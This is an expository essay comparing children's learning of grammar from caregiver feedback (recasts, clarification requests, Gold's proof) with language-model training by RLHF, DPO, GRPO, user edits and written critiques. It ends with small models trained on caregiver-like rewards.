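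A child who knows both "goed" and "went" might switch between them at random when repeating itself, but such switches would be equally common in both directions. For example, if the child says "goed" 30 per cent of the time, it would change from "goed" to "went" in 21 per cent of repetitions (0.3 × 0.7) and from "went" to "goed" in another 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.3). Saxton and colleagues found more changes towards the correct form than away from it, which is evidence that the question prompted children to improve.

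This shows that children can use a question to retrieve what they already know. It is less clear whether they make fewer mistakes the next day. They might, if saying the correct form strengthens it, just as Waller and colleagues think saying "mouses" strengthens the error.

### Recasts as therapy

Speech therapists deliberately use recasts with children who have developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language. In conversational recast therapy, the therapist picks a target, such as the past-tense ending, and recasts the child's sentences to include it. The child hears far more recasts of that form than they would at home.

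Frizelle and McKean (2022) discuss comparisons of this therapy with alternatives in *Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy*. In a study by Eidsvåg and colleagues, each child received recasts of one word ending and heard only models of another, which was the target ending for a paired child. The children made no gains on the endings they heard only as models. Proctor-Williams and Fey found that adding models to recasts did not further improve children's production of verbs. These results favour recasts over mere exposure, at least for children who have trouble learning from exposure.

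They seem to contradict Waller and colleagues, who found that models worked as well as recasts or better. But the children in the dream-machine game repeated the model themselves, and Frizelle and McKean conclude from the therapy studies that a chance to say the target form is important. One study found that recasts worked better in the short term if the therapist also got the child to say the correct form. So speaking practice may explain some of the benefit that researchers attribute to feedback.

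Frizelle and McKean could not rank the techniques with any confidence. Their underlying review covered studies from 2006 to 2020 and found none that varied the technique while keeping every aspect of the amount of therapy the same. The success of a technique in therapy also doesn't show that typical children need it.

### Gold's result

The best-known argument that children might need correction is based on Gold's 1967 proof that, for some sets of possible languages, no learner who hears only grammatical sentences can be certain of eventually finding the right one.

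A simple example is a set of languages that differ in how many times they allow "very" before an adjective. One language allows only "very old", another also allows "very very old", a third allows up to three, and so on. One more language has no limit. The child hears grammatical phrases in some order, with every grammatical phrase eventually appearing, and guesses a language after each. Gold counts the child as successful if its guesses settle permanently on the right language, whatever the order of the phrases.

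No method of guessing works for all these languages. A speaker could repeat "very old" until the child guesses a limit of one "very". The child must eventually guess this, or it would fail whenever the limit was one. The speaker then adds "very very old" and uses both phrases until the child guesses a limit of two, then adds a third "very", and so on forever. The speaker eventually uses every number of "verys", so the language has no limit, but the child never settles on that answer because it keeps changing its guess.

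Correction removes the difficulty. The child can assume that "very" can be repeated without limit until someone says that a phrase is ungrammatical. If four "verys" are too many, the limit is at most three, and a few more answers will show what it is.

Theorists who favour innate constraints combine this kind of reasoning with the premise that children get no correction. In *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, Dąbrowska (2015), a critic of the theory, lists the lack of negative evidence among the four arguments for innate grammar generally regarded as the most powerful.

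Gold's proof doesn't force a choice between correction and innate constraints, because it depends on a perverse speaker who chooses phrases to mislead the child. Real speakers don't do this, and they use some phrases much more often than others. Suppose that speakers of a language with no limit on repeating "very" use three or more "verys" in 1 per cent of phrases containing the word. A child who heard 500 independent phrases containing "very" from these speakers would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of never hearing three or more in a phrase (0.99 to the power of 500). A child who has heard none therefore has good evidence of a limit, even without being corrected.

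This evidence is less reliable for rare constructions, since a child may never hear a perfectly good sentence that people seldom have occasion to say. The child also needs to know roughly how often to expect a form, and has to learn that from ordinary speech too.

Constraints on the child's guesses would also solve the problem. If the child considers only languages that limit phrase length, it can guess the lowest limit that fits what it has heard, and it will be right once it hears the longest permitted phrase. Gold's result therefore shows that a learner needs something besides a list of grammatical sentences in arbitrary order. Correction, probabilities or suitable constraints would each be enough.

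### Learning from failed predictions

Pretraining a language model makes the token that came next in the text more probable and the alternatives less probable. If the model predicts a form that never occurs in that context, the form gradually becomes less probable. GPT-3 was fluent before RLHF, so a model can in principle learn to write grammatical English without correction.

Feedback might be necessary for learning English from as little language as a child hears. Dąbrowska estimates that a child hears about 42 million words between its first and fifth birthdays. GPT-3's training text ran to hundreds of billions of tokens. Someone who thinks children need feedback could argue that it makes up for this difference.

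Children may also learn from failed predictions. Waller and colleagues describe several studies of verbs that appear in two patterns, such as "He passed the book to her" and "He passed her the book". A child who mostly hears a verb in one pattern will expect that pattern. Hearing the other pattern makes the child more likely to use it afterwards, and the shift is larger when the pattern is unexpected for that verb. This happens without the child making a mistake aloud or anyone responding to what the child said.

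With adults, researchers can compare prediction and feedback more closely. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, taught 102 adults an artificial language over seven days. The learners judged whether sentences were grammatical and found out after each judgement whether they were right. The researchers scanned their brains on the first day. They also trained small language models on the same language, one to predict the next token, another to judge from labels whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third to learn from rewards.

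For each model, the researchers tested whether sentences that produced similar internal activity in the model also produced similar brain activity in the learners. The prediction model explained the largest share of the brain patterns that learners had in common, even though their task depended on feedback. Brain patterns related to the model trained on labels best predicted which learners would judge new sentences well on the seventh day. The reward signals did not significantly explain the shared brain patterns or predict the seventh-day judgments.

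This bears on the comparison with RLHF because Yang and colleagues separated correctness from reward, and reward matched brain activity less well. But a match between a model and brain activity doesn't prove that the brain learns as the model does, and the researchers warn that the models differed in their training inputs as well as their training objectives. All the learners got feedback, so the study can't show how well they would have done without it. They were also adults who read "incorrect" after every mistake, whereas a toddler hears a vaguer response, such as "hm?", and only occasionally.

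### Children whom adults rarely address

If feedback were necessary, children who got none would not learn to talk. Researchers can't withhold feedback, so they have looked for children who get unusually little.

One was Jim, a hearing boy with deaf parents, whose case Dąbrowska describes. He watched television often and occasionally played with hearing children, but had very little contact with hearing adults. At three years and nine months he understood little speech and said things like "My mommy my house ə play ball", where "ə" is an indistinct vowel. He supplied only 37 per cent of the small grammatical elements his sentences needed, while younger children who spoke in sentences of the same length supplied 64 to 81 per cent. When adults began talking with him individually, he improved rapidly, and by six years and eleven months he was above average for his age on most measures.

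Jim's case is evidence that hearing a language isn't enough to learn it, but it doesn't show that correction was what helped. Conversation also gave him speech that was addressed to him, at his level, about things he could see. Even infants seem to need something like this. *Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* describes experiments in which infants learned to distinguish the sounds of a new language from a live speaker, but not from television or audio recordings. Nobody could have been correcting the infants' pronunciation, because they weren't yet saying words.

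In 1962, Lenneberg described a boy who had never been able to speak but understood English well, including complicated sentences. People talked to him, but no one could recast his sentences, since he didn't produce any. He seems to have learned a good deal of grammar without feedback on his own speech, though we can't tell from his understanding whether he would have said "went" or "goed".

Evidence about more typical children comes from communities where adults rarely speak directly to young children. The anthropologists Ochs and Schieffelin reported that Kaluli adults in Papua New Guinea rarely treated infants as conversation partners, because they thought infants had no understanding. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten Tseltal Mayan children under about three in southern Mexico and found that people seldom spoke to them directly, but the children still seemed to babble, say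 their first words and combine words at roughly the usual ages. Among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, Cristia and colleagues (2019) estimated that people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four.

These children learn their languages, so frequent recasts from an attentive parent can't be necessary. It is less clear that they learn without feedback. Once a Kaluli child has begun to talk, adults teach language by telling the child what to say and having the child repeat it. Even for the Tsimane, one minute of speech to the child per daylight hour would add up to almost 300 hours in four years, assuming 12 hours of daylight a day. Brothers, sisters and cousins also respond to what a child says, and they may be less patient than a parent with a request they can't understand.

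Nikolaus and colleagues argue that signs of successful or failed communication are more likely than correction to be a learning mechanism that all children share. People need such signs in any conversation, whether or not they believe in teaching children to talk. Researchers have observed clarification requests in a range of languages and prompt caregiver responses in a range of cultures.

That makes it plausible that Tseltal and Tsimane children hear their own equivalents of "huh?". But evidence that adults say "huh?" to each other doesn't show that they say it to two-year-olds, or that two-year-olds learn grammar from it. Feedback would be shown to be necessary if children who hear fewer such requests learned worse even when they heard just as much speech. To show that it is unnecessary, someone would have to find children who took part in conversation and learned to speak grammatically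 even though nobody's response ever depended on whether the children had been understood, and it is hard to imagine such a conversation.

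## What a rater's preference tells a model, compared with a recast

A parent who answers "she goed home" with "Yes, she went home" gives the child the correct verb. A rater who compares the same two sentences and marks "she went home" as better makes much the same judgement, but the training data record only which sentence the rater preferred, so anything the model learns from the rater has to come from that preference. Raters seldom compare sentences this short.

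### From a choice to a reward

Engineers ask for comparisons because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people often find them easier than giving each answer a score, and make them more reliably. The reward model still has to produce a score, so its designers need a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) writes it with exponentials. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

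$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the equivalent form in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025):

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to 88 per cent and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent.

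A reward model trained on comparisons predicts a rater's choice only from the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of −2 and −3, so comparisons can teach the model that one answer is better than another but not that either is good. A rater choosing between "her goed" and "she goed" will probably prefer the second, although it still contains an error. A caregiver's "hm?" has an advantage here because it responds to a single utterance, without a second version for comparison.

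Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scored the response the rater preferred 1 point higher than the other, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scored that response 1 point lower, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The second case also changes the reward model more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice.

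If 73 of 100 raters prefer "she went" to "she goed", the reward model's average loss is lowest when it scores "she went" about 1 point higher. If all 100 preferred it, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew, and only some other limit on the training would stop the gap from widening. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose one answer, rather than how serious the fault in the other is. A trivial slip that everyone notices can lower an answer's reward more than a false claim that a quarter of the raters miss.

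### From a reward to a change in the model

If training did nothing but raise the reward, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The objective is to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the model's own answers:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

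$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed copy of the model made before this stage. The average of the logarithm of their ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

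Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, state the same objective with costs in place of rewards, together with its well-known solution. In terms of rewards, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the old probability of each answer is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled.

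Suppose a model can say only "she went" or "she goed" and starts with a 50 per cent chance of each. The reward for "she went" is 1 higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of "she went" then rise by a factor of $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, from even to 7.4 to 1. The model now says "she went" 88 per cent of the time and "she goed" 12 per cent.

The penalty keeps the model from always saying "she went". With rewards of 1 and 0, a model that says it 88 per cent of the time gets an average reward of 0.88 and loses 0.16 to the penalty, leaving 0.72. A model that always said it would get the full reward of 1 but lose 0.35, leaving 0.65. If the engineers had set β to 1, the best model would have said "she went" 73 per cent of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β at 0.1, it would almost never have said "she goed". How rare the error becomes therefore depends on both the raters' preferences and the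 engineers' choice of β.

The result also depends on the model's starting probabilities, because the formula multiplies them. If the model had said "she went" only once in 1,000 times, the same gap and the same β would raise that to about seven in 1,000. If it had never said "she went", no reward could raise the probability above zero. A recast, by contrast, can give a child a form the child has never produced.

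In practice, a rare correct form is an even bigger obstacle, because the algorithm can reward only the answers the model gives. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), when a model succeeds in only a small fraction ε of its attempts, reliably estimating even one component of the change that would improve it can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, that is about 1,000 attempts. RLHF avoids this problem with English verbs because pretraining has already made "she went" by far the more probable form.

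Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best model gives the reward that a model's probabilities imply:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between them. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

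$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In the example, the implied gap is 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) − 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5), which comes to 1, the same gap the example began with. DPO adjusts the language model itself until its implied gaps fit the raters' choices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the comparison with caregivers harder to defend. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the model doesn't have to generate any text while it learns. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues count RLHF as a form of interaction because people approve or disapprove of the model's own output. With DPO, people may have judged the output of an earlier version of the model, but the model gets no feedback on new attempts during training.

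### The comparison in bits

A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Song and colleagues put the usual signal in reinforcement learning for language models at a single bit per attempt and call this source "unreasonably uninformative". Unreliable raters provide less. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one and raters pick the better one 73 per cent of the time, each choice provides about 0.16 bits of information about which is better.

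A recast can carry more information than a rater's preference. Suppose a child says "Her goed shop" and suspects three places: "her", "goed", and the gap before "shop". If the child thinks each is as likely to be wrong as right, there are eight equally likely repairs, including no change. "Yes, she went to the shop" picks out one of the eight, which conveys three bits. A rater would need at least three comparisons to convey as much, even with perfect judgement and perfectly chosen pairs. The recast also supplies the words "she", "went" and "to the", so it helps even a child who has never noticed "went" and so couldn't have considered it as a repair.

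Three bits is an upper limit for this example, since parents also recast correct sentences and leave some errors alone.

A clarification request is closer to a preference than a recast is. Even if parents said "hm?" only after errors, it would rule out just one of the eight possibilities, that nothing was wrong. This would give the child 0.19 bits of information and leave seven possibilities to choose from. Like a preference, it leaves credit assignment to the learner, a difficulty that Liu and colleagues see in caregivers' indirect responses generally.

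For a single sentence, though, a preference can be much stronger evidence than a "hm?". If raters choose the better of two sentences 73 per cent of the time, an average of about ten comparisons gives odds of 99 to 1 on which is better. At the rates assumed earlier for clarification requests, a child needed about 530 uses of the sentence. The rater's advantage shrinks with ordinary answers, which may run to hundreds of words and differ in almost all of them, because the rater gives only one bit for all the differences together.

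People contribute surprisingly little information in total. A contractor who ranks four answers picks one of 24 possible orders, which conveys at most 4.6 bits. If the contractors for InstructGPT had ranked four answers to each of their 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have held about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, roughly as much as 3,000 words of plain text. Training on rankings and demonstrations together was enough to make raters prefer a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3 itself. This makes more sense if the feedback mostly selects among things the model can already do, because 19 kilobytes would teach a beginner very little English.

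Engineers can also get more information from each comparison by choosing it well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes how the original form of RLHF trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Parents can't select a child's sentences this way, and many of the sentences they respond to use grammar the child was already sure of.

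### Working out which words mattered

*SCAR* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the reward model scores only complete answers, so the reward arrives after the last token. The algorithm then has to divide that reward among all the answer's tokens.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model answer the same prompt several times and credits each answer with its own reward minus the group's average. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that every token in an answer gets the same credit. If "She goed to the park with Gran" scores below average, GRPO makes "park" and "Gran" less probable along with "goed".

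Over many rated answers, training can separate an error from the words around it. "Park" appears in good and bad answers alike, so the adjustments to its probability roughly cancel, while "goed" appears mostly in bad ones. A child who added up responses over many utterances would be using the same method. But a model in training can answer one prompt eight times and have the rewards compared, whereas a child who said the same thing eight times would learn little about grammar from the parents' responses.

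Engineers disagree about how much the lack of detail matters. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes a single reward per answer as a coarse and sparse signal that complicates credit assignment and can destabilise training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such sparse rewards work well in RLHF partly because the algorithm can carry the final reward back to every earlier step, and partly because human judgements of whole answers are typically informative and accurate. Both can be right if the signal is good but takes many attempts to learn from, since a model in training can make far more attempts than a child.

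One remedy is to assign rewards to smaller pieces of an answer. *SCAR* uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average change in the total when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. The players here are the words or phrases of an answer, so "goed" should get a low share and "park" an ordinary one.

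Estimating rewards for parts of an answer makes the reward denser, but no more like a recast. The rater has still only given a preference between two whole answers, and the finer detail comes from the reward model's estimates. When a child says "she goed" and a parent replies "she went", the parent has located the error. People could also locate a model's errors by judging each step of an answer separately, which engineers call process supervision. Process supervision falls in the middle of the scale of compression in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, between complete written critiques and a single number.

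*Text2Grad* (2025) links each comment to the stretch of text it is about, and rewards or penalises that stretch. In a test on a dataset of summaries, comments written by people gave better results than rewarding every token without marking such stretches. Critiques that a model wrote after step-by-step reasoning did better still. The improvement from human comments suggests that knowing where a fault lies is useful even without being given the right words.

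### Demonstrations and edited answers

A demonstration supplies the right words but isn't a response to what the learner said. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) compared demonstrations with rewards for a small model that started untrained. In some training steps, this learner and a teacher each completed a sentence from its first five tokens. The teacher was the same kind of model after long training. Another model scored each completion by how advanced its language was for the learner's stage of training. Between these steps, the learner trained on ordinary text prediction.

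Ma and colleagues measured how many training steps the learner needed to get halfway to its best predictions of common words. On text that includes much transcribed speech, prediction alone took about 870 steps. Adding rewards for the learner's own attempts reduced this only slightly, to about 790. Adding demonstrations without attempts cut it to about 400, and adding both cut it to about 130. On a collection of books, adding only the rewards slowed the learner slightly.

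A reward was of little use to a beginning learner until the learner had something better to copy. The advantage of combining the reward with the teacher's sentence fell from a factor of about seven to less than two when Ma and colleagues averaged over stricter thresholds for word learning. The teacher's sentence wasn't a recast, because the teacher continued from the same five tokens as the learner without building on the learner's continuation.

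An edited answer is the closest thing to a recast in the training of language models. For example, a user asks a writing assistant for an email, dislikes part of the draft and fixes it. The edit keeps the acceptable parts of the draft and supplies better words for the rest. Misra and colleagues point out that an edit can serve as three kinds of feedback at once. The edited text is a demonstration, the user's replacement of the draft with it shows a preference, and the number of changes is a penalty.

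They tested the first two uses on summaries and emails. A second language model played a user with hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" or "brief", and edited the assistant's drafts to fit them. After training, the researchers measured the word changes the simulated user still made as a share of the answer's length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
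|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The partial edits are like a parent's reply of "The sun fall down?" to "Sun fall down", which corrects only the article. For summaries, a model that imitated partial edits hardly improved, because it also copied the faults the user had left. A model that learned only that the edited version was better improved somewhat more. Misra and colleagues had predicted this from their mathematical analysis. Imitation works well when each edit brings the text close to what the user wants, and learning from preferences depends less on that.

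These two uses of an edit correspond to the two accounts of how recasts work. A child who treats "she went" as another example is imitating, while one who rejects "goed" because the parent said "went" instead is learning from a contrast, as Saxton proposed. For summaries, using the edits both ways worked far better than either use alone. For emails, it worked no better than the preference alone, and clearly worse when the edits were partial. The simulated user cared about style rather than grammar, and models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though the researchers trimmed this repetition before counting. The results are therefore a poor guide to children, but they do show that how much a correction helps can depend heavily on how the learner uses it.

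In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report another difficulty with learning from corrections. When they trained a model to edit answers as people do, it often copied the original answer unchanged. They suspect this was a shortcut, because human editors leave most of an answer alone, so a model that copies it gets most of the tokens right. A recast also repeats most of what the child said, so a learner that gives every word equal weight can miss the one or two words that were corrected.

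### Written comments

Comments in plain language can explain what is wrong without supplying a corrected version. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares comments with different amounts of detail. The simplest states only that the solution is incorrect, another adds the right answer, such as 7/25, and the most detailed goes through the solution step by step. The simplest comment resembles a clarification request, except that it leaves no doubt that there was an error. The comment with the right answer only partly resembles a recast, because "7/25" doesn't show which step went wrong.

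A single reward doesn't distinguish between different kinds of faults. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives the example of one response that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite treatment.

Song and colleagues tested how much critiques add to training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted a problem, received a critique from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tried again. One method trained the Llama model to give its improved second answer on the first attempt, and another trained it to predict the critique. The researchers then measured whether its first attempts, made without a critique, had improved.

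Before training, the model solved 6 per cent of logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 37 per cent, imitating the second answers to 80 per cent and predicting critiques to 88 per cent. The gains were much smaller on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, where the model solved 53 per cent with rewards alone, 55 per cent with imitation and 57 per cent with critique prediction. Imitating second answers worked less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

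With ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, the model learned to use a critique well in its second answer, but its first answers on knights-and-knaves puzzles were no better than without critiques. A child who repeats a recast immediately may likewise be no better at producing the corrected form unprompted.

Hübotter and colleagues used comments to solve the credit assignment problem directly. After the model has answered, it gets the feedback and calculates again how probable each token of its original answer would be. If a token has become less probable in the light of the feedback, training makes it less probable in future. The credit for a token is

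$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{question, feedback, earlier tokens})}{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})}.$$

In their example, the question asks for a program that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that counts up to and including n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The recalculated probabilities fall at the few tokens responsible for the mistake and hardly change elsewhere, although nobody has shown the model a correct program. (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the same calculation to users' complaints.)

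On a set of competitive programming problems where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, this method reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, against 41.2 per cent for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It also helped when there were no comments. In that case, the researchers used a successful answer as feedback on a failed answer to the same question, which is roughly what a recast does. In tests of scientific reasoning and tool use, average accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO.

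The method works because the model already understands "Don't include n" and knows enough about programs to see what the comment applies to. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains grew with model size, and they suggest that larger models are better at learning from their context. A two-year-old understands much less. "We don't say 'goed'" is rich feedback only for a child who can follow the sentence and knows roughly what to say instead. Rich verbal feedback therefore works better for a learner that already has a language than for one still acquiring it.

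Even a fluent model doesn't always learn more from detailed comments than from numerical scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes a method that trains a model to produce whichever answer fits a given comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable comment before the question. The model had learned what the comments meant, since its accuracy on one of five mathematics tests was 68.5 per cent after a favourable comment and 17.1 after an unfavourable one. Averaged over all five, though, the method scored 38.7 per cent, about the same as the 38.4 that GRPO scored using numerical scores from the same critic.

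This may be because the method links a comment to a whole answer, whereas the more successful methods used comments to repair particular attempts. Song and colleagues' critic was also far larger than the learner, so some of their gain could come from the critic being better at solving the problems, rather than from giving feedback in words instead of numbers.

### Who gives the feedback

Most of the critics in these experiments were programs. A Qwen model wrote the comments for Song and colleagues, another Qwen model simulated the user for Misra and colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano supplied both comments and scores in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. That paper's reason for using a model is that human feedback is expensive and hard to standardise. Training on simulated comments from casual users raised the mathematics score from 27 per cent to 32.8,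 while simulated comments from a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3.

To collect written feedback from people, Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries, who wrote two to ten sentences about each answer. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept the comments from the three people whose judgements agreed best. Other people then edited the answers to follow the comments. After cleaning, the data included comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. A typical comment was about 440 characters long. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English, that is some 400 bits, although many of those bits reflect the comment's wording rather than what is wrong with the answer.

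Wang and colleagues trained one model to comment on answers and another to edit them, rather than using these comments to reward the model that writes the answers. When a user asks a question, the answer passes through both models, as if a parent corrected everything a child said before anyone else heard it. The system did well on a test of difficult requests, but the model that writes the first draft doesn't learn from the comments on it.

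Models and programs have also taken over much of the judging outside such experiments. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model evaluates answers against principles written by people. For mathematics and programming, engineers increasingly use a program to check the answer, as Hübotter and colleagues describe. The reward is 1 if the code passes its tests or the answer matches the known solution, and 0 if not. With these methods, the feedback can still be a single number for a whole answer, but a person no longer judges the answer.

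This evidence doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's reward comes from people, and any figure would depend on what counts as coming from people. Even in InstructGPT, people's preferences reached the language model only through the reward model. When a model judges answers against written principles, people wrote the principles and the text that the judge was pretrained on. When a program checks a sum, a person may have chosen the problem, but the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

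## Small language models trained on caregiver-like rewards

Researchers can test how feedback affects a language model by training two identical copies on the same text, giving feedback to only one, and comparing what the copies produce. They can't run a similar experiment on children, because they would have to stop a family from saying "hm?" to a child for three years before testing the child's grammar.

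Fourtassi likens such a model to a laboratory animal. Scientists who study perception or memory can control an animal's experience, but no animal learns a human language, so he uses an artificial learner. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* mentions "controlled rearing" of language models as a way to study how they acquire grammatical constructions. It also recommends training data that is as child-like as possible, other things being equal, because children generally don't learn language from text like Wikipedia.

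Models also help researchers separate kinds of feedback that children receive together. A child often hears "okay", "huh?", recasts and praise from the same parent within a minute. Training a separate copy of a model on each kind shows what effect each can have alone.

The results may not apply to children. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* says it is contentious whether language models are valid models of human cognition. Critics object that children have innate biases and learn through physical experience and social interaction, with feedback in real time, whereas the models depend on statistical patterns in fixed text. But even a model that is not much like a child can help show how a learner could use weak, noisy feedback, which Marcus complained nobody had explained. If a small model with no built-in grammar becomes more grammatical with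 such feedback, its training procedure is one possible explanation.

### Turning caregivers' responses into a reward

Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) set out the procedure in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, and Liu and colleagues followed its broad outline to compare several kinds of feedback. Liu and colleagues used a tiny version of GPT-2, with two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. They first trained separate copies on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words to predict what caregivers said in the CHILDES transcripts, leaving out the children's speech. Ten million words is about what a child hears in a year, by Dąbrowska's estimate.

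To train the reward model, the researchers pair each child's utterance in the transcripts with the caregiver's next response, and a program labels the response, for example as a clarification request such as "hm?". The reward model then learns to predict the label from the child's utterance alone. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* found that caregivers ask for clarification more often after ungrammatical utterances, so the reward model should score sentences like "I need some milk" higher than sentences like "need some milk".

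In the last stage, the learner gets the first word or two of an utterance and completes it. The reward model scores the result, and proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, makes high-scoring utterances more likely. Training runs for up to 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances, about six million in total. The researchers then compare the rewarded learner with the copy trained only to predict caregivers' speech.

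No caregiver takes part in the last stage, just as no rater takes part when engineers optimise a chatbot. The language model receives only a number based on how likely a caregiver would have been to say "hm?" in response. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the reward model doesn't learn from comparisons. A caregiver responds to a single utterance, so the reward model can predict that response directly, without the Bradley–Terry rule.

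The reward model's score is better feedback than any single response a child gets. At the rates assumed earlier, one "hm?" is only weak evidence that an utterance was ungrammatical. A reward model that had learned those rates would assign a predicted risk of 0.183 to every ungrammatical utterance and 0.136 to every grammatical one. The difference is small but consistent, because the model has already averaged out the effects of background noise and inattentive parents, which a child would have to do alone.

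### Rewarding utterances that need no clarification

The models that Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded for avoiding clarification requests produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on caregivers' speech. This is direct evidence that the way caregivers use "hm?" and "what?" contains information that can improve a learner's grammar.

However, the rewarded models did no better on minimal-pair benchmarks. These tests pair a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and check which the model assigns a higher probability. In Fourtassi's example, a model should rate "The dogs in the park are jumping" as more probable than "The dog in the park are jumping". Two common benchmarks are BLiMP, a general test of English grammar, and Zorro, which adapts the method to the language in CHILDES. Nikolaus and Fourtassi showed that other types of feedback could in principle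 raise the scores, so the tests were not simply too hard for these models.

### Which feedback helped

Liu and colleagues used the same approach to compare clarification requests with acknowledgements, replies that reuse the child's sentence frame, replies that stay on the child's topic, and warm replies. One program measured how well a reply stayed on topic by comparing its meaning with that of the child's utterance. Another estimated the warmth of replies from their wording.

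For each reward and each amount of pretraining, the researchers ran both stages of training from three random starting points, because a single run might do well or badly by luck. They sampled up to 10,000 utterances at a time from each trained model and graded them with the automatic labeller that Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues built for children's conversations. The table gives the estimated change in the probability that an utterance was grammatical, compared with the model trained only on caregivers' speech. The estimates adjust for utterance length and made-up words.

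| What the reward favoured | 1 million words of pretraining | 10 million words of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the sentence frame | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| No clarification request | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgement | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Warm reply | −0.038 | −0.031 |
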